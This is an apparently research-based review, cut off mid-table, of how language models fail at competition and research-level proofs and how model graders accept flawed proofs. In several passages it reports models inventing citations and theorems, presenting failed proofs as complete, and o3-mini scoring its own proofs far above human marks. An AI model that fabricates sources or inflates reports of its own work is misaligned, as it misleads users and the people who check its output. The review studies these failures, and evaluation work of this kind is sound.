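*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts per problem, for a total of 264 solutions. Four judges, all with experience of national IMO teams or the last stage of team selection, marked the solutions out of 7, with two judges on each problem. Most models earned less than 5% of the points. The best, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42.

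The judges recorded the first error or inadequate explanation in each failed solution and put it in one of four classes. "Logic" covers fallacies and unjustified leaps, "assumption" covers unproven or incorrect assumptions, "creativity" covers solutions whose whole strategy was wrong, and "algebra/arithmetic" covers serious miscalculations. Logic was the most common class. The judges also noticed that models, especially OpenAI's o3-mini, often called a vital step "trivial" without proving it. The prompt had told every model to include all steps, so a request for brevity can't explain the gaps.

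One of the problems concerns a polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every divisor of P of degree k has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking supposed that all the roots were real and looked for a contradiction, but then took the roots to be 1, 2, …, n. For that polynomial, the divisor (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) has no zero coefficients, which gives the contradiction. The model concluded that the result holds for every polynomial. A proof has to cover other roots too, and for those the same choice of divisor can fail, since (x − 1)(x + 1) = x² − 1 has no x term. On the same problem, Claude 3.7 reached a conclusion about one coefficient and extended it to the rest without an argument.

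Some proofs also used hidden premises or invented sources. In a geometry problem, o3-mini's proof relied on the unstated and false premise that a certain point lies outside a circle. In all four of its attempts at the last problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro cited works that the researchers could not find, including a paper with an emoji in its title.

Calculation errors were relatively rare, and most came from the original DeepSeek-R1. It once calculated the sum of the fourth powers of 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1 as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016. The correct sum is divisible by 8, but the model's was not, so it wrongly ruled out a value that the problem asked for.

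Mahdavi and colleagues ran a larger test, of five models on 455 problems from the IMO shortlists of 2009 to 2023, and the results were no better. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with 3.8% of its solutions fully correct, while o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 had none. The evaluators could mark a solution with more than one of six fallacies, and their team lead checked that they applied the definitions consistently.

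"Inventing wrong facts", which includes inventing theorems, was the most common fallacy in four of the five models and the second most common in the fifth. "Proposal without verification" was second overall. It means proposing a method without showing that it works, often after a phrase such as "It is easy to show that". Proof by example, circular reasoning, trial and error, and calculation mistakes were less common.

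The mix of defects depended on the problem. When a problem asked for a final answer, models more often argued from examples or by trial and error, presumably because a few small cases are enough to guess the answer. When there was no answer to guess, they more often invented facts or left a method unverified. Geometry proofs had more invented facts and circular arguments than proofs in other topics, and fewer proofs by example. The share of each defect measured on one set of problems therefore may not carry over to another, even for the same model.

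Guessing could often produce the right final answer. DeepSeek-R1 answered 63.2% of the problems that had a final answer correctly, but none of those solutions was fully correct. A program that only compared final answers would have passed them all.

### What counts as a failure

By mid-2025, newer models were producing many valid proofs. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems from school and university competitions. Thirteen judges with IMO-level backgrounds labelled each proof correct or incorrect, and 43% were correct. Two judges read about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them.

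The judges wrote a short justification for each verdict, but the researchers did not use these to count defects. They did find that in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions did the model say it could not solve the problem, and all but five of those came from OpenAI's o3. The prompt had asked models to say when they were unsure of a step. Graders therefore get very little help from the models, which nearly always present a failed proof as finished.

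The judges also reported recurring errors, including overgeneralisation. In a geometry problem about all acute triangles, Grok 3 Mini checked the equilateral triangle, where the claim is easy, and then tested one other triangle numerically. The numbers did not quite match, but the model attributed the difference to rounding errors and declared the result true for every acute triangle.

Another common error was turning an inequality the wrong way round. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 had positive numbers a, b and c with abc = 1, and wanted to show that a certain total T is at least 2. Write S for the sum of their cube roots. The model correctly showed that

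T ≥ 3 − S/3 and S ≥ 3,

and concluded that T ≥ 3 − 1 = 2. But a larger S makes 3 − S/3 smaller, so the second fact says that 3 − S/3 is at most 2, and nothing follows about whether T reaches 2. In this case T is the sum of (a + b)/(a + b + 1) over the three pairs, and it is in fact always at least 2. Testing numbers would therefore not have exposed the bad step. It also doesn't fit well under any of the seven recurring defects. It is simply an invalid inference.

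Grading rules affect which defects appear among the failed proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges to pass any proof that would earn at least 5 points out of 7. A proof loses one point for omitting an easily settled edge case, so it could still pass with that defect. Judges could fail a proof for calling a step trivial when it wasn't obviously so. Partly because of these rules, a tally of the failed proofs would contain many unproved steps and few minor omitted cases.

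### Two thousand proofs labelled by a model

Guo and colleagues produced 2025's most detailed breakdown of proof defects. They had ten models each write one proof for each of 200 problems, which ranged from middle school to university level. They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro label all 2,000 proofs using ten named failure modes and an "others" category. A proof could have several labels.

Four kinds of defect accounted for most of the failures. A "logic violation" is a single step that breaks a rule of logic or algebra. A "hidden assumption" is the use of a theorem or operation without showing that its conditions hold. A "vague argument" appeals to intuition, a picture or the word "obvious", and an "incomplete proof" is missing an essential part. Overgeneralisation, circular reasoning, badly chosen cases, neglected end points and changes to the problem were much less common.

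The mix of defects was similar across the ten models, although their success rates ranged from 14% to about 60%. On harder problems, the shares of logic violations, vague arguments and incomplete proofs rose, and the share of hidden assumptions fell slightly. This fits the olympiad studies, in which models that could not find the key step tended to assert it.

Human readers also graded 240 of the proofs, but only as pass or fail. Their verdicts agreed well with Gemini's, with a correlation of 0.88. Nobody checked the failure modes in the same way. So there is good evidence that most of Gemini's "fail" verdicts were right, but the finding that "vague argument" is more common than, say, "circular reasoning" relies on one model's reading.

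### How far olympiad results have moved

The models in these studies are now well behind the best ones. By June 2026, leading systems scored competitively on olympiad-style problems, according to Banerjee and Bhattacharjee. One system, Magenta, solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO. A year earlier, most models in the USA Olympiad test earned almost no points outside the two easiest problems.

The 2025 frequencies are therefore best treated as a historical record. They describe proofs that models wrote when most of the problems were too hard for them, and such proofs often had several serious defects. Stronger models fail less often, and there is no particular reason to expect the same mix of defects in their remaining failures. Researchers need harder problems to see how current models fail when a problem is beyond their ability.

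### Research problems

In the first round of the First Proof project, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (*First Proof*, 2026) published ten research questions that they had already solved, each with a proof of roughly five pages or less, and whose answers they had kept off the internet. They gave GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think one attempt at many of the questions and found that both struggled. They set no formal marking scheme, but later released their solutions with comments on the models' answers.

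Banerjee and Bhattacharjee used those comments to sort the failures into four modes:

- **Citation fabrication** is the invention of a paper, a lemma or an attribution. On a question in algebraic topology, models cited lemmas that did not exist, and at least one attempt seems to have made up a whole paper.
- **Premise smuggling** covers unsupported claims such as the false "fundamental result" about probability measures.
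- **Silent reformulation** is the solution of an easier, related problem, as with the random process that used a construction the question had excluded.
- **A local-to-global gap** is a failure to check that correct local steps fit together, as with the surface that a model smoothed near each corner.

These modes are real, since the mathematicians who set the questions described them. But each is based on only one or two questions, so the list is very weak evidence of how often they occur. The categories also overlap. On a question in representation theory, a model appealed to a "standard" existence result that, according to the setter, has never held. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee classify this as citation fabrication, but it could equally be a smuggled premise. In another answer, the model stated a correct bound and then sketched a proof that the setter thought unlikely to work. They classify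 this as a weak form of local-to-global gap, but it could equally be an unproved step.

The finding of at least one smuggled premise in each of eight new proofs is weak evidence of how common the defect is. Only one reader judged the proofs. They came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model than those in the original test, and answered only three questions, which the researchers had picked because the setters' comments pointed to smuggled premises or invented citations. Even a random sample of eight would be consistent with a wide range of rates. If only 69% of a model's failed proofs had the defect, all eight in such a sample would still have it about one time in twenty.

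Another problem with the "eight out of eight" figure is that almost any proof that failed as these did would count as premise smuggling. All five proofs of yes-or-no questions reached the wrong answer, and the other three had serious gaps. A proof of something false must contain a false step, and the category is broad enough to include real theorems used where they don't apply. The audit confirms that premise smuggling occurs in research-level proofs, but it doesn't show that it is more common than other defects.

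The result on citations is also weak. An automatic search extracted 22 citations from the eight proofs and matched 16 to papers in an online archive, leaving six unresolved. The audit confirmed no fabrications, but the matching was loose enough to pair one genuine reference with a paper on gravitational waves because of a shared surname. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee read the setters' comments as showing that invented citations dominated among the stronger models. Their own result differs, and they say they can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or from the choice of questions.

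In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four systems on ten new problems and obtained 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard in June 2026 to grade them, without knowing which system had written which solution. Two or three referees read each solution and rated it as a journal would: essentially flawless, in need of minor revisions, in need of major revisions, or rejected. Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution with one of the top two ratings.

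According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system solved six or seven problems, and ChatGPT-5.5 Pro on its own solved four or five. The counts are uncertain because some solutions were on the border between minor and major revisions. Solutions that needed only minor revisions counted as solved, so some passing proofs contain a few errors that are easy to correct.

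The referees repeatedly noted that solutions tended to treat the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest steps. Sometimes the solutions said that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and sometimes they cited a paper that did not contain the result. Specialists were thus still finding unproved steps and invented theorems a year later, in proofs from much stronger systems. The referees' observation is not a count, but it is probably the most relevant evidence for anyone grading today's models.

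Mostly correct proofs may be hard to check because the defect is in the place where the reader needs the most expertise. If nine pages out of ten are careful and correct, someone who reads only parts of the proof will mostly find good work. Abouzaid told Harvard FAS that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions".

The referees also found that several solutions to one problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author almost line by line, down to its labels, without citing it. This would be plagiarism in a human paper, but it doesn't belong among the defects because it doesn't affect whether the proof is valid.

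### How the categories match

The studies' categories only roughly match the seven recurring defects. Dekoninck and colleagues did not classify the failures afterwards, so their column lists the headings a model used when it pointed out possible problems to the judges.

| Defect | Petrov and colleagues | Mahdavi and colleagues | Dekoninck and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | Banerjee and Bhattacharjee |
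|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unproved step | Logic; assumption | Proposal without verification | Oversimplification; skipped computation | Vague argument; part of incomplete proof | Premise smuggling; local-to-global gap |
| Omitted case | No separate class | Part of trial and error | Missing edge cases | Wrong division; boundary neglect; part of incomplete proof | None |
| Hidden premise | Assumption | None | None | Hidden assumption | Premise smuggling |
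| Generalising from examples | Logic | Proof by example | Overgeneralisation | Over generalisation | None |
| Circular reasoning | No separate class | Begging the question | None | Circular reasoning | None |
| Misapplied or invented theorem | No separate class | Inventing wrong facts | Non-standard works or theorems | Part of hidden assumption | Citation fabrication; part of premise smuggling |
| Changed problem | No separate class | None | None | Transformation error; part of incomplete proof | Silent reformulation |
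| Outside the seven | Algebra/arithmetic; creativity | Calculation mistakes | Wrong final answer | Logic violation; invalid construction; others | None |

Unproved steps are among the most common defects wherever researchers looked for them. Mahdavi and colleagues found them to be the second most common fallacy, Guo and colleagues list them among four main failure modes, and the Harvard referees found them repeatedly. There is also strong evidence that misapplied and invented theorems are common, although different studies describe them differently. Circular reasoning and generalising from examples appear regularly but seem less common overall. The agreement between studies matters more than any single ranking because they used different problems, models and readers.

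The frequency of omitted cases and changed problems is much less clear. Guo and colleagues report low shares for "wrong division", "boundary neglect" and "transformation error", which suggests that both defects are rare, but their "incomplete proof" category is large and must include some omitted cases. It also includes changed problems, since their example is a proof of only one direction of an "if and only if" statement, which this report counts as a changed problem. Without a breakdown of that category, nobody can say how common either defect is.

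### What the frequencies cannot show

A common defect may still be easy to catch, and none of these studies reports how often graders miss each kind. AdvancedMathBench comes closer, because its experts classified flawed proofs that graders had accepted.

Graders in early 2025 could miss even obvious defects. Mahdavi and colleagues asked their five models to judge correct solutions from an online forum and solutions that each contained an obvious fallacy. The models accepted between 31% and 50% of the flawed solutions and between 26% and 52% of the correct ones, so their verdicts barely distinguished the two. But a few months later, GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, about as often as the judges agreed with each other. How easy a defect is to catch depends on the grader, and counts of defects in proofs don't measure the grader's ability.

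The reported frequencies also depend on how defects are counted. Petrov and colleagues recorded only the first failure in each solution. Suppose 100 flawed proofs all have an unproved step near the beginning, and 60 of them also omit a case at the end. A count of first failures gives 100 unproved steps and no omitted cases. This method undercounts omissions the most, since a judge will usually reach some other error first.

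Allowing several labels per proof avoids that problem but makes the shares harder to interpret. In the same example, 60% of the proofs omit a case, but only 37.5% of the 160 labels are for omitted cases. Mahdavi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both allowed several labels, so a fallacy's share of their labels can be well below the share of proofs that contain it. Several defects in one proof also make the grader's task easier, because it can reject the proof for the most obvious defect without detecting the others.

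A model that labels defects can count only the ones it detects. Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade solutions using a marking scheme and a correct solution. It still gave its own solutions an average of 19.5 points out of 42, compared with 0.9 from human judges, and often awarded points for unjustified reasoning. If such a grader had classified the failures, unproved steps would have looked rare.

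Gemini 2.5 Pro was a much better labeller than that, but Guo and colleagues also show how much the results depend on which model does the labelling. Gemini failed 1,418 of their 2,000 proofs, while DeepSeek-R1 failed 1,154 of the same proofs and Doubao 1.6 failed 989. So Gemini failed at least 429 proofs that Doubao passed. Some of the difference comes from Gemini being too strict about unfamiliar theorems, which would inflate the "incomplete proof" category. Some of it is presumably real defects that Doubao missed. If those were mostly of one kind, a classification by Doubao would have ranked that kind lower.

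Gemini also judged proofs by two versions of itself. It found relatively few logic violations and vague arguments in them, which the researchers suggest helps explain why the Gemini models scored highest. The other two judges also ranked those models first, so their lead is probably genuine. But the published breakdown by failure mode comes only from Gemini, which may be more likely to miss a gap in an argument it would have written the same way. Dekoninck and colleagues found some evidence of this problem, since three of the four models they tested were worse at judging their own proofs than those of the other models.

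A model can also influence human labels. For much of the Open Proof Corpus project, the judges had summaries in which o4-mini pointed out possible errors. The researchers found no significant change in how often the judges' verdicts agreed with o4-mini's after the summaries were introduced. This suggests that the summaries didn't sway the verdicts, but the judges may still have become more likely to record the errors o4-mini pointed out, and to overlook others in proofs they were going to fail anyway.

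## Flawed proofs that graders accepted, sorted by defect

To find out which defects a grader accepts, researchers must compare its verdicts with an expert's on the same proofs and describe each defect that only the expert found. Few studies of naturally occurring proofs have described these defects. The most detailed results come from VerifierBench, the part of AdvancedMathBench that tests graders.

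### Proofs chosen to be hard to grade

VerifierBench contains 888 proofs written by language models, each annotated by an expert. The problems come from undergraduate exams, doctoral qualifying exams, textbooks and a Chinese contest for university students. Kong and colleagues had several strong models write proofs for each problem, then had one grader, Intern-S2-Preview-35B, judge every proof several times. They dropped proofs with an obvious verdict and kept plausible ones on which the grader's verdicts varied. Experts with doctoral-level training removed malformed proofs.

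This selection makes the collection harder to grade than a random sample of model proofs. Flawed proofs that Intern-S2 always rejected or always accepted were likely to be dropped, so VerifierBench probably contains few defects that this grader easily detects and few that it always misses. The defects it always misses would be the most useful for a study of misses.

The annotators read each proof to the end, or at least to its first fatal error, and described what was wrong. They could see assessments written by models but were told not to trust them. One proof was meant to show that, among all smooth closed curves around a given area, the circle has the smallest perimeter. Its argument is that a curve with the smallest perimeter must be a circle, so the circle has the smallest perimeter. The annotator marked this as a fatal error because the proof never shows that such a curve exists. The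 same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number. If N is the largest, then N² can't be larger than N, so N must be 1.

The annotator also marked a recoverable error in an earlier step, where the proof mixes two sign conventions. The benchmark counts a proof as valid only if it has no errors, recoverable or not. This error alone would therefore have made the proof invalid, and a grader that accepted it would have been counted as missing an error. Some of the "flawed" proofs that graders accepted would probably have satisfied an ordinary examiner.

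Eleven graders judged the proofs without a reference solution. The share of flawed proofs they rejected (the true negative rate) ranged from 37.9% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 73.8% for GPT-5.5 at its "high" reasoning setting, so even the best grader accepted about a quarter of them. Part of this range reflects strictness rather than skill, since Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs and GPT-5.5 accepted only 78.4%. Strictness doesn't explain the whole range, because GPT-5.2 rejected more valid proofs than GPT-5.5 but caught fewer flawed ones.

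### What two graders accepted

Kong and colleagues sorted the flawed proofs that two of the graders accepted, GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" (its highest reasoning setting) and Intern-S2, the much weaker model they had used to select the proofs.

| Error in the accepted proof | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| **Strategy-level errors** | **11 (10%)** | **34 (14%)** |
| Wrong aim, such as disproving a true statement | 0 | 1 |
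| Misread problem | 11 | 33 |
| **Assumption errors** | **1 (1%)** | **5 (2%)** |
| Unjustified assumption | 0 | 4 |
| Misapplied theorem | 1 | 1 |
| **Reasoning errors** | **74 (66%)** | **152 (61%)** |
| Unjustified leap | 51 | 100 |
| Circular reasoning | 3 | 6 |
| False mathematical claim | 5 | 14 |
| Miscalculation | 15 | 32 |
| **Structural errors** | **25 (22%)** | **59 (24%)** |
| Incomplete argument | 14 | 45 |
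| Wrong reference to an earlier step | 11 | 14 |
| **Other** | **1 (1%)** | **1 (less than 1%)** |
| **Total** | **112** | **251** |

The "reasoning errors" heading covers four different defects. About two thirds of the proofs under it have an unjustified leap, which this report calls an unproved step, and almost none have circular reasoning. In most of these proofs, then, a claim that needed proof is only asserted, though a reader who saw only the headings might conclude that graders have trouble with logic in general.

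Unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments together make up 58% of the flawed proofs each grader accepted, although one grader accepted more than twice as many as the other. The shares may match because both graded the same collection, which has its own mix of defects.

Wrong references are the least serious errors, and they make up a tenth of GPT-5.5's misses. For example, a proof might credit an equality to step 4 when it derived that equality in steps 2 and 3, though the mathematics is otherwise correct. An editor would want to fix the reference, but the proof still establishes its conclusion, so this report doesn't count the error as a defect.

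Some of the boundaries between the classes are also doubtful. Kong and colleagues illustrate "misread problem" with a proof that replaces the condition |x| > M with x > M and so never deals with large negative x, which could equally be classed as an omitted case. Their example of an "incomplete argument" is a proof that takes limits at two points without checking that a function is continuous there, which is closer to a hidden premise. Because some hidden premises may be counted under other headings, the near absence of assumption errors from the table is weak evidence that graders catch them.

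### From shares to rates

The percentages in the table are shares of misses, and Kong and colleagues don't report how many of VerifierBench's invalid proofs have each kind of error. But the published figures do limit what the miss rates could be. GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs and had a true negative rate of 73.3%, so there were roughly 420 flawed proofs. Intern-S2 accepted 100 with an unjustified leap and 151 with other errors, so between 100 and about 270 of the flawed proofs had an unjustified leap. GPT-5.5 accepted 51 of these, which puts its miss rate for unjustified leaps between 19% and 51%. The same calculation for incomplete arguments gives a range of 7% to 31%. Both ranges assume that each proof has one label, whichever grader accepted it. Because the ranges overlap, we can't tell which of the two errors is harder for GPT-5.5 to catch.

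Comparing the graders with each other is more informative because both read the same proofs, so the unknown number of proofs with a given error cancels out when we divide one grader's misses by the other's. Overall, GPT-5.5 accepted 45% as many flawed proofs as Intern-S2. The figure was 31% for incomplete arguments, 33% for misread problems, 51% for unjustified leaps and 79% for wrong references, so GPT-5.5's advantage was largest in the first two categories. The counts are small, though, and the gap between 31% and 51% could be due to chance.

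GPT-5.5 was also the stricter grader, rejecting 95 valid proofs compared with 17 for Intern-S2. Kong and colleagues attribute 94 of the 95 to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a harmless choice of notation as a real error. Yet GPT-5.5 also accepted 51 proofs with an unjustified leap. Many of its mistakes in both directions therefore seem to concern how much a proof may leave out, which mathematicians themselves disagree about. A stricter threshold would presumably catch some of the 51 flawed proofs, but it would also reject more valid ones.

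### What GPT-5.5 gets wrong as a prover

Kong and colleagues also had GPT-5.5-xhigh write proofs for 245 problems. Their automatic grading system, which they trained on expert annotations, failed 94 of them. The errors look very different from those it missed as a grader:

| Error | Share of its 94 failed proofs | Share of the 112 flawed proofs it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy-level | 44% | 10% |
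| Assumption | 13% | 1% |
| Reasoning | 28% | 66% |
| Structural | 2% | 22% |
| Other | 14% | 1% |

As a prover, GPT-5.5 most often failed by misjudging what needed to be proved. It did this in 27 of the 94 proofs, for instance by declaring a true statement false and building a "counterexample". It left an argument incomplete only once. As a grader, it accepted 14 incomplete proofs but none that misjudged what needed to be proved.

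Kong and colleagues conclude that a model that can avoid an error when writing a proof can't necessarily detect it in someone else's. That may well be true, but the comparison supports it less than it seems to. The 94 failures are GPT-5.5's own, while the 112 accepted proofs came from a collection by several models. Weaker provers make more reasoning and structural errors. Reasoning errors accounted for 46% of Intern-S2's own failed proofs, and structural errors for 10%. If the collection contained many proofs with these errors, GPT-5.5 would accept many of them even if it missed every kind of error at the same rate.

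The way the proofs were chosen may also explain why GPT-5.5 accepted no proofs with the wrong aim. If a problem says "prove that" and the proof ends by denying the statement, a grader can find the error just by comparing the two. Most such proofs would get the same verdict every time, so the selection would have removed them before GPT-5.5 graded them.

On the 31 problems at the level of doctoral exams that VerifierBench shares with the proof-writing test, the models that wrote more correct proofs also tended to reject more flawed ones, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across the eleven models. The correlation between proof-writing success and balanced F1 was only 0.21, because some of the best provers also rejected many valid proofs. GPT-5.5-xhigh accepted barely half of the valid proofs for these problems.

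### Rejections that miss the defect

A grader can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason and overlook its actual defect. A table of accepted proofs leaves out these cases, but Kong and colleagues' second scoring includes them because it takes the graders' reasons into account. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, checked whether each grader's written assessment pointed to the same step as the expert's annotations and gave materially the same reason. It agreed with human experts on 96.7% of a sample of these comparisons. Under the second scoring, the graders' average true negative rate fell by 12.3 percentage points, from about 57% to 45%.

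A rejection earned full credit if it identified all the relevant errors, three quarters if it found the main one but was otherwise imperfect, and half if it missed the main one. The 12.3% is therefore not the share of flawed proofs rejected for the wrong reason, since even a grader that never gave the right reason would keep half its score. GPT-5.5-xhigh fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, about three quarters of its original score. It could have always found the main error but overlooked smaller ones, or it could equally have identified all the relevant errors in half its rejections and missed the main one in the other half.

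Scores fell by very different amounts when graders' reasons also had to match the expert's. Claude Opus 4.8 lost only 2.9 points, from 37.9% to 35.0%. It rejected few flawed proofs, but its reasons for doing so usually matched the expert's. GPT-5.5-xhigh rejected nearly twice as many and lost 18.2 points, so some of its lead on verdicts alone came from rejections with incomplete or wrong reasons.

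### One point instead of all, one branch instead of two

Published tables rarely show the accepted proofs. Pandit and colleagues describe two steps that ByteDance's open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted. Both come from Hard2Verify, their collection of 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad problems.

One recurring defect is generalising from an example. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two polynomial expressions are equal at a single value of x, then treated them as equal everywhere and matched their coefficients. Different polynomials can be equal at one point, as x² and 2x are when x = 2. The human annotators noted that the equality "holds only at one point", but Seed-OSS-36B marked the step correct without mentioning the generalisation.

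The other solution, by Claude Sonnet 4, is to a problem whose answer is the even integers, so it has to show that no other real number α works. In one step, it wrote α as m + β and dealt with odd m and β between ⅔ and 1. The annotators pointed out that the step omitted the case where m is even and β is between 0 and ⅓, which includes numbers such as 2.2. They also objected that it used a theorem about how multiples of a number are distributed without giving the estimate it needed. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step despite both defects.

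These two examples are among many. Seed-OSS-36B's published scores imply that it accepted about 97% of the correct steps and 63% of the flawed ones. Hard2Verify has 780 flawed steps, so the grader accepted nearly 500 of them. The number of separate defects is smaller, because Pandit and colleagues also count a step as flawed if it relies on an earlier mistake. They describe accepting partial or under-justified claims as a recurring theme in the outputs they inspected, but don't give a count.

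Sorting the misses by defect would reveal very little for weaker graders. Pandit and colleagues found that the weakest graders marked almost every step correct. Such a grader misses every kind of defect at nearly the same rate, close to 100%, so its misses reproduce the mix of defects in the proofs it read.

How well graders do also depends on which model wrote the proof. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each graded steps from all three models, and all of them found errors most easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest prover. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. If someone measured how often graders miss omitted cases, the rate would therefore also depend on which model wrote the proofs.

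### Seven acceptances, all wrong

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* describes an attempt to reduce manual grading by having GPT-5 grade 48 proofs by a weaker model, 24 for each of two hard problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 proofs were wrong, but GPT-5 accepted seven.

GPT-5's miss rate was about 15%, which is low by VerifierBench's standards, but every proof it accepted was flawed because it received no valid ones. The share of accepted proofs that are flawed depends on the mix of proofs a grader receives, and this is the extreme case. Neither giving GPT-5 a correct solution nor taking a majority vote of five verdicts solved the problem.

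The researchers print one of the seven proofs. The problem asks for all positive whole numbers k such that

C(n, 0)<sup>k</sup> + C(n, 1)<sup>k</sup> + … + C(n, n)<sup>k</sup>

is a multiple of n + 1 for every positive whole number n. Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The answer is all even k, and the proof gets this right. It also gives a sound argument that no odd k works.

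For even k, the proof starts from the fact that the sum S counts certain tables with n rows. It arranges the rows of each table around a circle with n + 1 places and puts a marker in the remaining place. Rotating the circle sorts these arrangements into groups of n + 1, so the number of arrangements is a multiple of n + 1. These steps are correct, but the next step equates the number of arrangements with the number of tables, which would make S a multiple of n + 1 as well.

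But the marker can be in any of the n + 1 places, so each table gives n + 1 arrangements. The total number of arrangements is (n + 1) × S, which is a multiple of n + 1 whatever S is, so the argument proves nothing about S.

A simple test exposes the error. Nothing in this part of the proof uses the fact that k is even, so if it were valid it would work for odd k too. With k = 1 and n = 2, the sum is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which isn't a multiple of 3. The argument for even k therefore contradicts the proof's own argument about odd k. GPT-5 nevertheless wrote that "the bijection and counting are clear" and passed the proof. (A bijection is a one-to-one correspondence, here the false one between arrangements and tables.)

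The proof describes how to go from an arrangement to a table and back, then falsely claims, in a line a reader can point to, that the two procedures undo each other. So not every flawed proof that strong graders accept is a sketch with something missing. The researchers don't describe the errors in the other six proofs, so we can't tell how typical this one is.

### Ten missing steps

*Not All Proofs Are Equal* compares the style of correct proofs, using an automatic checker to discard incorrect ones first. The checker compares a solution's final answer with the known one, then uses gpt-oss-120b to judge whether every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

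To test this checker, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on 200 randomly chosen solutions and read the 17 on which the two disagreed. The checker was wrong about 13 of these. It had accepted ten solutions that omitted an important step and rejected three correct ones. It rejected two of those three because their reuse of an earlier argument by analogy was not stated explicitly enough.

All ten solutions had a gap in the argument, but the design made this likely. The checker had already removed every solution with a wrong answer, and with them many of the false claims and miscalculations that lead to one. The remaining solutions had the right answer, and a gap in the argument is an obvious way for such a solution to fail. Most of the ten followed an approach that could plausibly have become a proof if the writer had finished it.

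The researchers also read only the solutions on which the two models disagreed, so they would have missed any circular proof that both models accepted. The ten cases are therefore errors that a stronger grader could correct, and the defects that both models overlook may be of a different kind. Spot checks that compare two graders have the same limitation.

### Hidden premises and disputed labels

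Graders also miss hidden premises, though there is less evidence about these. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares human and automated marking of university-level proofs, gives an example from graph theory. The proofs relied on a correspondence between a network drawn in the plane and its "dual", which has a point for each region of the drawing. This correspondence requires the network to be connected (all in one piece), but the proofs never stated that assumption. A human expert gave them half marks, while the automated graders didn't penalise the omission enough.

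The same study found that a grader could identify a fatal error or a missing assumption and still award generous partial credit. Whether this counts as a miss depends on how the score is used, because a training system that used only the score would reward the proof even though the grader's comments mention the defect.

Asking a grader to name the defect in each flawed proof may not be a reliable way to get the missing counts. In *GTBench* (2026), a benchmark on graph theory, the automated grader and the experts disagreed about the main type of error on two topics. On one, the experts classified most of the errors as hallucinations, while the grader put the same answers mainly under "wrong algorithm". On the other, which concerned long paths in a network, the grader identified incomplete reasoning as the main problem and the experts chose a different category. The researchers suspect that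 graders struggle with subtle errors about definitions in long proofs. If so, a grader's classification would undercount the defects it is worst at recognising.

### What natural proofs can settle

The evidence from natural proofs suggests that when a capable grader accepts a flawed proof, the flaw is probably that something is missing. Unjustified leaps and incomplete arguments make up most of the sorted misses on VerifierBench, and all ten misses in the proof-quality study are omissions. The two collections differ in difficulty and in how their proofs were chosen, so the pattern is less likely to be peculiar to one of them.

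Unproved steps are among the most common defects in model proofs, so graders may accept many of them even if they notice omissions as reliably as other defects. None of the studies so far gives a separate miss rate for each defect.

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) is a partial exception. It uses separate graders for four defects: generalising from particular examples, logical gaps, inappropriate approximations and arithmetic errors. The researchers compared each grader with human labels, counting agreements and both kinds of disagreement, and report strong agreement. These counts give a miss rate, but only for a grader looking for one named defect in solutions to one type of problem. A general grader, which isn't told what defect to look for, could do considerably worse.

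VerifierBench could yield much more information, because its annotators commented on the flawed proofs that graders rejected as well as those they accepted, and Kong and colleagues have released the data. Sorting all of the roughly 420 flawed proofs by defect would give a reasonably precise miss rate for unproved steps, but less precise rates for rarer defects. If there were 20 circular proofs and a grader missed five, for example, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to almost 50%.

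Collecting more proofs fixes this slowly, because researchers can't choose which mistakes a model will make. Ospanov and colleagues give this lack of control as a reason for inserting errors into correct solutions.

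## Experiments that plant a known defect in a proof

Researchers who plant known defects in correct proofs can calculate how often graders miss each kind of defect. Studies of proofs with naturally occurring errors have mostly been unable to provide these rates.

Planting defects also makes comparisons between them fairer. Take this correct solution of x² = 5x:

> If x = 0, both sides are 0. If x is not 0, dividing by x gives x = 5. So the solutions are 0 and 5.

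Removing every mention of 0 from the proof produces the earlier example of a hidden premise. Replacing 5 with 6 produces a miscalculation instead. The two flawed versions have the same subject and a similar style, so if a grader rejects only one, the reason is probably the difference between their defects.

If a grader misses a defect around 30% of the time, measuring that rate to within ten percentage points either way takes about 80 proofs with the defect. The main experiment on mathematical and scientific arguments has at most 32. As with natural proofs, a rejection also doesn't show that the grader found the right defect.

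### Ninety-five arguments with one defect each

*Theoria* gives the clearest results for each type of defect. It describes a grading system that rewrites an argument as a series of small steps and checks each one separately. The paper compares this system with an ordinary whole-proof grader on 95 machine-generated arguments, each with one planted defect. Both graders used GPT-5.5 with web search.

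| Planted defect | Arguments | Caught, whole proof | Miss rate | Caught, step by step | Miss rate |
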